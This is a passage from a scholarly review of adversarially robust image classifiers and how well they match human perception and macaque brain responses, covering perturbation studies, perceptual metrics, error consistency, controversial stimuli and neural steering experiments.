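Gaziv and colleagues also tested a second robust network with the same design and training but a different random start. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this network. This gap was much smaller than the one between people and standard networks, which tiny changes can fool. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect did not depend on an especially brief glimpse.

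Whether these images fool people depends on what counts as the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues treated the original label as correct because they believed people would still give it if they had enough time. Gaziv and colleagues made larger changes, which often add visible features of the new category, as changes that follow a robust network's gradients tend to do. Someone who calls the altered dog a frog may therefore be describing the picture accurately. If so, the images would not be adversarial examples in the usual sense and would resemble the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues counted as invalid.

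The experiment is strong evidence that robust networks have learned some of the directions in which small changes matter to people, but weaker evidence that they divide images into categories as people do. Reznik and colleagues point out that partial correspondence is enough for such changes to carry over, whether they target people's answers or, as in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), the activity of neurons. For example, a network that recognised dogs only by their faces could be used to make other animals look like dogs by giving them dog faces. People would also see those animals as more like dogs, but the network would miss every dog seen from behind.

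### Using the changes to teach people

The same method can make an image easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used a robust ResNet-50 to raise the score of the correct class instead of lowering it. In one experiment, 62 people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. They identified 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those altered by a change of ℓ2 size 20. Three ordinary tools for improving light and contrast had no significant effect, although they changed the images more.

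The network's score for the correct class also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find difficult. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect human response, the photograph shown for the correct response had the higher score 72% of the time.

Talbot and colleagues combined the two findings in a training course for unfamiliar categories. They tested it on four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and healthy or precancerous colon tissue. Learners classified 128 images and saw the correct answer after each one. The course began with the easiest images, altered by an ℓ2 size of 8. Over the first six of eight blocks, it gradually added harder images and halved the size of the alteration with each block. The final 40 test images were random and unaltered.

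Compared with people who trained on random, unaltered images, those who took the course improved their margin above chance by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. They also finished training 20% to 23% sooner. The researchers then tested parts of the method separately on the first two tasks, with these average scores on the final test:

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
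|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with the changes shrinking over time | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier images first | 49% | 44% |
| Easier images, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full course | 60% | 47% |

Chance is 25% in both tasks. Altered images alone helped people recognise unaltered ones later, so the changes must have drawn attention to features that distinguish the categories. In the moth photographs, for example, they enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one species. Easier images in shuffled order helped about as much as altered images whose changes shrank over time, and the full course was not significantly better than either. Showing the easier images first gave no significant gain for moths.

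The altered images also show where the network's categories are too narrow. Large changes made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, unlike real moles. The skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, so doctors who learn from the altered images might learn a version of melanoma that is less useful for patients with darker skin.

### Where successful attacks fall

An attack could be large enough to see and still affect parts of the image that people do not use. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) therefore measured two properties of 283 networks in *Adversarial Alignment*. Perturbation tolerance is the average ℓ2 size of the smallest successful attack they could find. Adversarial alignment is the rank correlation between the places where the attack changes an image and the places that matter to people. To locate the places that matter to people, they used maps from ClickMe,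 an earlier project in which people marked the parts of objects that help to identify them, often the faces of animals and the wheels of cars.

The attacks on each network used 1,000 photographs. More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and tolerance was 0.70), but these perturbations overlapped less with the human maps, which show the parts of the object that people marked (the rank correlation between accuracy and overlap was −0.53). A network with 78.98% accuracy had an alignment of 0.38 with the human maps. The most accurate network, at 89.57%, had an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to avoid the parts people had marked.

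Adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks tolerated large perturbations and had moderate alignment, but their accuracy on ordinary photographs was low.

The researchers compared them with networks trained by harmonization, which uses the human maps directly. It adds a term to the usual loss:

L = classification loss + λ · Σ over scales i of ‖ Pᵢ(g)⁺ − Pᵢ(h)⁺ ‖₂

Here g is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer, and h is the human map for the same photograph. Pᵢ reduces each map to a coarser scale, and the superscript + means that negative values are set to zero after rescaling. The term penalises the network for relying on different parts of the photograph from those people rely on, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Nearly 200,000 training photographs had human maps.

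A harmonized ResNet-50 had a lower average tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.69 versus 23.95), but it was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonized networks also overlapped more with the human maps than attacks on any other network. Both methods therefore improved on the usual combination of tolerance and alignment, but only harmonization did so without losing accuracy.

The attack used only three steps of PGD, and a stronger one might find much smaller perturbations, especially for networks whose gradients are hard to follow. High tolerance in this experiment is therefore not the same as high robust accuracy. Linsley and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a stronger attack, but only in a very small test.

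Alignment also measures where a change falls but not what it looks like. An attack that covers a monkey's face with faint noise would overlap well with the human map, yet people might still easily see the monkey. Harmonized networks have an advantage on this measure because their training rewards agreement with maps of the same kind. Researchers would have to show people the images, as Gaziv and colleagues did, to find out whether the attacks also alter what people see.

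### Perceptual distance

People can also judge how much a change matters when it does not alter the category. In the usual test, they see a reference image and two others and choose which of the two is more like the reference. A network makes the same choice by comparing its internal responses. If φ(x) is the list of numbers with which it represents image x, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

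sim(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁) · φ(x₂) / ( ‖φ(x₁)‖ ‖φ(x₂)‖ )

The perceptual distance is then √(1 − sim). The network picks the image at the smaller distance, and its score is the share of trials on which it agrees with people. Guessing would score 50%.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared standard and robust versions of CLIP and of DINO, a network trained on images without labels. They made the robust versions by giving the standard ones further adversarial training at 4/255. One method, FARE, keeps the representation of an attacked image close to the original network's representation of the clean image:

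min over φ of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ) ‖₂²

The other method, TeCoA, trains the network to match attacked images to the names of their classes. Neither uses human judgments of similarity.

The researchers tested the networks on two collections of human judgments. NIGHTS contains detailed synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour, shape and number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. The attack changed the reference image by up to 4 levels.

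| Network | Training | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | Standard | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% |
| CLIP (convolutional) | FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| CLIP (convolutional) | TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% |
| CLIP (transformer) | Standard | 85.1% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| CLIP (transformer) | FARE | 90.6% | 71.5% | 74.1% |
| CLIP (transformer) | TeCoA | 91.9% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
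| DINO (transformer) | Standard | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% |
| DINO (transformer) | FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% |

Robust training improved the CLIP networks' agreement with people even on unaltered images, although it made them less accurate at classifying such images, as it usually does. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses non-robust features, which carry little information about what an image shows. These features might affect the distance between two representations more than they affect classification, because the distance counts every difference, whether or not it is relevant to the class.

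Most of the robust networks' advantage on NIGHTS disappeared when the researchers also trained the networks on its human judgments. The standard convolutional CLIP then scored 95.4% and its FARE version 95.3%. On BAPPS, which they had not used in training, the robust version still led, 74.9% to 71.2%. Robust training thus partly replaces direct training on human judgments, and it still helps on a different kind of comparison.

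The benefit depends on how researchers make the measure robust. Researchers trained LipSim, an earlier robust measure, using a standard measure that agreed with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS trials, but no version of LipSim agreed with them on more than 88.5%.

### Perceptual straightness

Video provides small changes that no attacker designed. From one frame to the next, an object moves slightly or the light shifts, and a network's representation changes with it. Perceptual straightness describes the path that the representation follows. If xₜ is the representation of frame t, the step from the previous frame is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature at that point is the angle between successive steps:

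cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / ( ‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖ ) )

The curvature of a whole video is the average of these angles, and a straighter path has a lower average.

Suppose a white dot moves along a row of three black pixels. The frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the steps are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between them is 120°. A representation that recorded only the dot's position would go from 1 to 2 to 3, with an angle of 0°. A straight path makes the next frame easier to predict, because the next step resembles the last one.

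Earlier experiments had found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in raw pixels. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026; first presented at a conference in 2023) tested whether networks straighten videos too in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*. Standard image classifiers, including vision transformers, mostly made the paths more curved than in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier produced straighter paths at its output than its standard counterpart did, and most produced straighter paths than those in the pixels.

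Training with larger ℓ∞ bounds gave straighter paths. Networks trained with ℓ2 bounds had the straightest paths, though the size of the ℓ2 bound made little difference. In a set of CIFAR-10 networks, those that straightened the videos more also classified more images correctly under attack.

Networks that are robust to corrupted photographs or to small shifts of the image did not straighten videos as adversarially trained networks did. Filters modelled on early human vision straightened videos in the first stages of a network, but later stages could undo the straightening.

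The effect did not extend to networks that label every pixel or predict the next frame of a video. Harrington and colleagues argue that a straight output would not help in these tasks, because the correct output changes from frame to frame in a complicated way. In classification, straighter paths were associated with steadier answers. On a collection of videos unlike the training images, the probability that a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the correct label varied less over time than it did for a standard ResNet-50.

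Straightness is easy to compute and needs no new human participants, but a network can achieve it without seeing as people do. For example, a representation that recorded only the average brightness of each frame would follow a straight path through a slow sunrise, whatever else happened in the scene. Robust networks rely less on fine detail, which changes quickly when objects move, so they might straighten videos partly by discarding it. Some networks that tolerate small shifts also blur their signals but did not straighten the videos, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Measuring the curvature of blurred videos would show how much straightening the loss of detail can produce by itself.

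## Agreement with people on categories and errors

A network's labels can match people's in accuracy, in errors and in the boundaries between categories, and some of these matches are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose a person and a network each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly. The person may still fail on blurred pictures and the network on sketches. Even if both fail on the same ten pictures, they may disagree about pictures outside the test, such as one that looks partly like a lion and partly like a golden retriever. Each kind of match therefore needs its own kind of experiment.

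Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that two observers who use the same strategy should make errors on the same images. Errors on the same images do not prove that two observers share a strategy, though, because different strategies can produce identical answers.

### Error consistency

Error consistency is the extent to which two observers succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If the observers are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

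c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this with the observed share, c_obs, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the earlier example, two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 88%, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. Out of 100 images, each observer gets 10 wrong, and both are wrong on 4 images instead of the 1 expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always succeed and fail together, 0 if they do so only as often as chance predicts, and negative if less often.

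Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa can be interpreted as the share of images on which one copies the other's result, responding independently on the rest. A kappa of 0.33 therefore corresponds to copying on a third of the images.

This reading fails when the accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high kappa can go. People recognised 87% of the line drawings in the tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, and a robust ResNet-50 recognised about 26%. They would agree on 32% of the drawings by chance. Even if the network recognised only drawings that people also recognised, they would agree on just 39%, so their kappa could not exceed about 0.10. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) conclude in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*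 that such gaps in accuracy explain at least part of the low kappa between people and networks.

Kappa also ignores which wrong answer was given, because it records only whether an answer was right, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. A person who mistakes a dog for a cat and a network that mistakes the same dog for a truck count as agreeing.

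### Errors of adversarially trained networks

The main source of human data is *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected 85,120 responses from 90 people to 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and photographs with added noise. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers then tested 52 networks on the same images, including five ResNet-50 networks from one series, trained with increasing ℓ2 bounds.

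| ℓ2 bound in training | Accuracy on altered images | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Kappa rose with the bound even though accuracy fell slightly at the larger bounds, so more of the robust networks' errors were on images that people also got wrong. A closer match in accuracy does not seem to explain the rise, because the average squared difference between the network's accuracy and people's was almost the same at a bound of 5 (0.087) as at 0 (0.086).

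However, the gain is small. Another standard ResNet-50 in the same study had a kappa of 0.208. The gap between it and the standard ResNet-50 in the series is about half the gap between the standard and most robust networks in the series. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, reached 0.281 without adversarial training.

Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised kappa in other designs, by 0.04 to 0.07 across three convolutional networks and a transformer, and under both norms where they tested both. The robust networks reached kappas of 0.226 to 0.247, but their average accuracy on the altered images fell by 1 to 8 points.

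Neither study reported confidence intervals for individual networks. Klein and colleagues calculated them for the 52 networks by repeatedly resampling the trials, and found that every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The gap between networks and people remained clear, but many of the differences between networks did not. A gain that recurs in four designs is better evidence than a gain in a single pair of networks, although all these comparisons rely on the same human responses. For future experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, which leaves enough errors to compare.

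More recent networks have not closed the gap. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a newer set of altered images, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between networks and people. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the images are different.

### Images built to divide two networks

Ordinary test images are a weak test of category boundaries because accurate networks mostly agree on them. Two digit classifiers that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of the test digits. Networks may also be right for different reasons. For example, people tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could tell pets from wild animals by the traces each camera leaves in the image and still score well.

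Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for images that two networks classify differently with high confidence. In the simplest version, the search tries to raise the score

min( p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) )

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities given by networks A and B, and a and b are two different classes. The score is high only if A confidently labels the image a and B confidently labels it b. A person who sees a single class in the image must disagree with at least one of the networks, so each such image provides evidence about which network is closer to human judgment.

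In an ordinary adversarial attack, researchers assume that a small change to an image leaves its correct label intact, which is not always true. Controversial stimuli do not require this assumption, because researchers ask people to label the images after making them. The search for controversial stimuli can also move far from the training images, where two networks that agree on the test set may behave very differently.

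Golan and colleagues made 720 controversial digits from nine MNIST classifiers and 840 controversial pictures, in two batches of 420, from seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each image started as random noise. Participants rated how likely each of the ten classes was to be present, so they could also answer that they saw nothing recognisable. The researchers measured how well each network's answers correlated with people's across these images and some ordinary test images.

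When a robust network and a standard one disagreed, people tended to side with the robust one. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted human judgments better than any of the standard networks. On MNIST, a network trained with an ℓ2 bound did better than the standard networks, but one trained with an ℓ∞ bound was not clearly different from them. No network in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

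On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, however, a standard network predicted people's judgments best. The robust networks' advantage came from the unusual images, which standard networks often labeled as objects that nobody could see in them.

When the search set two robust networks against each other, the images were often unrecognisable. Both networks fail on such images, but these failures are little evidence of where the networks place the boundary between, for example, cats and horses. Standard training teaches classifiers to tell object classes apart but not to reject images that show no object.

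### Robust networks against one another

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator could produce. They used BigGAN, which makes a picture from a list of 128 random numbers and a description of its class. The search adjusted those numbers and the mixture of two classes to minimise

−log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x)

This sum is close to zero only when the two networks give different answers, each with nearly full confidence. The search generated 22 candidate pictures at a time, scored them with both networks and shifted the next batch towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so masked gradients could not have affected it.

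The four robust ImageNet networks described earlier form six pairs. For each pair, the researchers used every ordered combination of two classes from a list of eight, which included lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck. They kept the three most controversial images for each of the 56 combinations, giving 1,008 images in total (6 × 56 × 3). All contained object-like forms, though some were hard to describe.

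Sixty people each judged 168 images, with ten people per image. For each image, they chose between the networks' two labels, with no time limit, and rated their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Network | Agreement with people on images aimed at it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

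The networks also performed similarly to one another when people were certain of their answers, matching those answers on 48.0% to 52.6% of trials. The majority answer from other people matched on at least 92.6%. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

Another measure gave more weight to trials on which the person was confident and the network strongly preferred one label. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores were not. All four scores were far below the human noise ceiling.

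The researchers also tested each network on the images designed to make the other three disagree. Agreement with people was higher, between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the network that the images targeted. This resembles the result for model metamers, where one network often fails to recognise metamers generated from another.

Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench, none of which were used to make the images, gave similar results. Their agreement with individual participants ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%. Two participants who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average, which is 14 percentage points higher than the networks' average (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Pairs of networks agreed on only 67.2% of the images.

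### Objections to the experiment

Poor agreement was partly inevitable because the researchers chose the images to divide the networks. The two targeted networks give opposite labels to every image, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. This fixes the average of the four scores at about 50%, however good the networks are. If two networks each misclassified only one picture in a thousand, and never the same one, the search would select those rare pictures, and each network could still be wrong on half of them.

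Scores near 50% therefore show that no network did much better than the others, but they don't measure how often a network disagrees with people. To check whether the test could reveal a better match, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose answers followed one network's category preferences, with enough random variation to match the disagreement among real people. That network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images aimed at it. Any of the four networks would have stood out in the same way if it had shared people's category boundaries.

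The scores on images aimed at other networks have no such fixed average, so they are better evidence of a general mismatch. They still do not show how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs, because the researchers selected pictures on which robust networks disagree. Other robust networks with similar designs and training may also do poorly on the same pictures.

The search did not look for pictures that people disagree about, and people may have hidden weaknesses of their own. Testing this would require a search that used thousands of judgments to find pictures that one person sees differently from everyone else. The comparison with the 17 additional networks only partly removes this imbalance between networks and people. The search did not directly target those networks or the participants, but it used networks much like those 17 and no people.

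The reported comparison also has no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training moved the category boundaries closer to people's or further away. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that it moves them closer, at least for small images. The new experiment shows that adversarial training does not make them match people's.

Among the 17 networks, agreement with people did not rise significantly with clean accuracy, robust accuracy or size (rank correlations from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few networks, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The networks also differed in design, earlier training and data, any of which could hide an effect of robustness.

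All the networks came from work on a single threat model, ℓ∞ at 4/255. Networks trained with an ℓ2 bound might do better, as one did in the digit experiment. Gaziv and colleagues also used ℓ2-trained networks to make image changes that altered what people reported seeing. Repeating the experiment with standard, ℓ2-robust and ℓ∞-robust versions of the same network would test this possibility and supply the missing baseline.

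### How much of the image space robustness constrains

Disagreements among robust networks are evidence, even without human data, against inferring human-likeness from robustness. That inference assumes that a network trained to ignore the same small changes as people must rely on the same features. Four networks trained against the same threat model confidently gave conflicting labels to 1,008 pictures. When two networks disagree about a picture, at most one can be right, so this training does not determine where the category boundaries lie.

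The small size of the bound helps explain why. Changing every value in an ImageNet image by 4 levels moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 6, while Gaziv and colleagues measured a median distance of about 132 between natural images. Two networks can therefore both give stable answers near every training image and still classify the rest of the image space differently.

Even a perfectly robust network could differ from people on the controversial pictures, because it would only have to be stable near photographs, and the pictures did not have to lie there. It might still have fewer ways to differ from people than the four networks, which are only partly robust. Much larger bounds would cover more of the space of possible images, but they would also begin to include changes that alter what people see.

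The evidence better supports the more cautious version of the argument, that robustness helps networks resemble human perception but doesn't guarantee it. Robust training affects networks' answers on images far from the training images. It makes their errors slightly more like people's, and people side with robust networks over standard ones. Reznik and colleagues accept that robust networks share some sensitivities and invariances with people, but argue that this partial match can coexist with large disagreements about categories.

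### Classifiers that model the images themselves

If robust training provides too little guidance on images unlike photographs, a different training task might provide more. A standard classifier learns only which label goes with an image, whereas a generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that best accounts for the image it receives. It therefore has to learn about the whole image, including details not needed to tell the classes apart.

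In the experiments by Golan and colleagues, the model that best predicted human judgments of digits had a separate generative model for each digit. For CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to assign high probability to realistic ones. The hybrid had the same basic design as one of the standard networks, so design alone does not explain its advantage. When only the controversial CIFAR-10 images were counted, though, it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks.

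Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, extended the idea to large models that make pictures from text. To classify an image with a diffusion model, they added noise to it and had the model remove the noise once for each class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this at different noise levels and chose the class with the smallest average error:

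ŷ = the class c that minimises E[ wₜ · ‖x − x̃(xₜ, c, t)‖₂² ]

Here xₜ is the image with noise level t, x̃ is the model's reconstruction, and wₜ is the weight for that noise level. They used the same 17 sets of altered images and human responses as the 2021 study.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (diffusion) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
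| Parti (generative, not diffusion) | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP with 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B (a very large standard classifier) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with diffusion-style noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |

Imagen's kappa was the highest reported on these images at the time, though people still agreed with one another much more. The other two generative models did no better than CLIP, and Parti's kappa was slightly below that of the most robust ResNet-50 in the 2021 study. All three generative models were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

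A model can have a human level of shape bias without making the same errors as people. Stable Diffusion and Parti were close to people's average shape bias of 96%, but their kappas were ordinary. When Jaini and colleagues added noise to a ResNet-50's images during testing as well as training, its shape bias rose to 78% while its kappa fell to 0.18.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of generative training, because the models differ in size, training data, image resolution and the system that interprets the text. The method is slow because a diffusion model has to reconstruct the image many times for every possible class.

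Nobody has yet shown that generative classifiers place category boundaries where people do at the scale of ImageNet. The 1,008 images and the human answers are public, so researchers could first run generative classifiers on them. That would be a lenient test, like the one given to the 17 additional networks, because the search for those images did not target generative classifiers. A stricter test would create new images that a generative classifier and a robust one label differently, then ask people which label fits. A classifier with human-like boundaries should give the chosen label for most of these images, as the simulated one did.

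## Agreement with recorded brain responses

A network and a person can give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers also compare network activity with brain activity. Many of the recordings come from macaques, mostly from V4, about midway along the ventral stream, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at its end. Researchers use electrodes to count spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons produce. One electrode often picks up several neighbouring neurons, so researchers refer to neural sites rather than single neurons. In people, researchers usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

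### Encoding models

The units of a network do not correspond one to one with neurons, so researchers have to translate between them. They do this with an encoding model:

1. They show an image x to a trained network, whose own weights stay fixed, and take the activations φ(x) in one layer.
2. They fit a linear map, a set of weights w and a constant b, so that the weighted sum of the activations matches a site's recorded responses r.
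3. They use the map to predict the site's response to new images, r̂(x) = w · φ(x) + b.

A layer can have many thousands of activations, while an experiment may supply only about a thousand images, so countless sets of weights would fit the recordings perfectly. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ ( r − w · φ(x) − b )² + λ‖w‖²

The last term favours small weights, and λ sets how much it counts.

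Researchers can test an encoding model by prediction or by control. In a prediction test, they correlate r̂ with the recorded responses to natural images that were not used to fit the model. In a control test, they follow the model's gradient to change an image until the model predicts a chosen response, then show the animal the new image and check whether the site responds as intended.

### Why many networks tie on prediction

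Very different networks predict brain responses about equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) compared nine network designs with fMRI responses to 62 object images and found that all nine predicted the responses well after training and fitting. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks have correlation scores within 0.1 of one another for high-level visual cortex, where the maximum score is 1.

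The fitted map is partly responsible, because it can select any network features that happen to match a site's responses. Another cause is that some features of natural images nearly always occur together. Suppose a site responds to the outline of a face. Most photographs that contain the outline also contain hair, so a model that detects only hair would predict the site's responses quite well. An image with the hair changed and the outline intact would reveal the model's error, but such images are rare among ordinary photographs.

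These ties may help explain why brain similarity and robustness are so weakly related on standard benchmarks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* compared 144 networks on Brain-Score, a large collection of such tests. The average neural score explained 9% of the variance in robust accuracy when the attack could change each pixel value by up to a quarter of a level. When the limit was one level, it explained 3%, which was not statistically significant. Networks that better matched responses to texture in V2, an early visual area, tended to be more robust, while scores based on fMRI were often negatively related to robustness. All the attacks were much weaker than the usual ones, which allow changes of up to 4 levels.

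### Steering single sites

Prince and colleagues compared how well a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one could predict and control neural responses. They recorded from face-responsive parts of the inferior temporal cortex in two macaques and fitted an encoding model based on each network to responses to 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two models predicted responses to other photographs almost equally well.

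The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites in each animal and ten starting photographs. For each site, each model produced 11 versions of each photograph, with predicted responses rising in steps from below the site's response to the original to above it. The macaques saw these images the next day. The table gives the average correlation between intended and recorded responses.

| Animal | Images from the robust network | Images from the standard network |
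|---|---|---|
| First macaque | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second macaque | 0.711 | 0.308 |

In the first macaque, the gap was several times the standard deviations between sites (0.055 and 0.116). The researchers judged by eye that the robust network had changed the contours of faces, while the standard network had changed local textures such as hair and fur.

The comparison might favour the robust network because of the size of the image changes. The researchers matched the two sets of images by predicted effect, and a robust network usually needs a larger change to the pixels to produce the same effect on its own output. Smaller changes may have less effect on neurons. That would still count against the standard model, which predicted large effects from them, but it would not show much about whether the changes went in the right direction. Prince and colleagues partly addressed this in a further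 experiment by testing both models on the same controversial stimuli, images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

A larger study extended the result beyond one network design and one brain area. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques in V4, anterior IT and V3, an earlier visual area. The team tested ten networks, and all but AlexNet predicted responses to natural images about equally well. The adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer steered neurons consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Researchers in this field now also use robust networks as tools. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, for example, bases its models of V4 neurons on a layer of a robust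 ResNet-50.

### Why a good predictor can steer badly

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) attributes the dissociation to the fitted weights. Prediction depends on the product of the weights and the features of natural images, while control changes the image in the direction given by the weights. A weight on a feature that hardly varies in natural images can therefore be badly wrong without harming prediction much.

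Suppose a recording site responds only to a coarse feature, so its response is r = x₁, but the fitted model is r̂ = x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ is some fine detail. Suppose also that across natural images x₁ has a variance of 1, x₂ has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The wrong weight on x₂ adds an error with a variance of only 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, so the model's predictions still correlate with the site's responses at about 0.96.

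Now the researchers use the model to make an image that should excite the site. The most efficient change is proportional to the model's weights, raising x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 3. The model predicts an increase of 1 + 9 = 10, but the site's response increases by only 1. Recording noise can easily hide an increase that small.

The same model could still evaluate an image made by a better model if that image differed from the original only in x₁, because the faulty weight would not matter. This matches the macaque experiments, where Wang and colleagues report that some networks that could not drive neurons could still predict which images from other networks would drive them. Networks that failed at control also tended to change fine details, as the theory predicts.

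The theory concerns the regression, where the size of the errors in the weights depends on the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the recordings. Robust training could reduce the effect of these errors. If Srinivas and colleagues are right that it makes networks less sensitive to changes that make an image less realistic, those changes would alter the features less, so a wrong weight would cause a smaller error in the predicted brain response.

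### Steering several sites at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues attempted the harder task of pushing a group of IT sites into a chosen pattern of activity without otherwise disturbing it. They used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 bound of 2 and fitted it to about ten sites at a time, using the sites' responses to at least 10,000 photographs. They tested the altered images the next day.

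If Δ is the change in the responses of n sites and û is a vector of length 1 that points towards the chosen pattern, the intended effect is Δ · û. The side effect is the length of what remains, scaled to allow for the number of sites:

‖ Δ − (Δ · û)û ‖ / √(n − 1)

Effects are measured in σ, the standard deviation of responses to natural images, so a range of 4σ covers about 95% of normal activity. In four experiments with three macaques, the intended effect averaged 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect. Averaging the changes over many images raised the ratio to 4.9, because the side effects differed from image to image and partly cancelled out. In one example with a single target site, natural images produced 54 to 294 spikes per second and the altered versions averaged 514, though the alterations were hard to see.

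The model predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the macaques' neurons showed. Some of that gap comes from the fitting. When the researchers replaced the macaques' neurons with simulated ones taken from the network itself, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was still five times lower than predicted, even with as many images as ImageNet contains.

The experiment showed that a robust network can be used to steer a small population of neurons. It had no standard network for comparison, so the evidence that robustness makes the difference comes from Prince and colleagues.

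### How sensitive real neurons are

If small changes to an image can steer neurons, the neurons cannot be indifferent to small changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured how sensitive they are. For each IT site, they estimated

s(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | r(x) − r(x + δ) | ] / σ

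where r is the site's response and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered images. Dividing by σ puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

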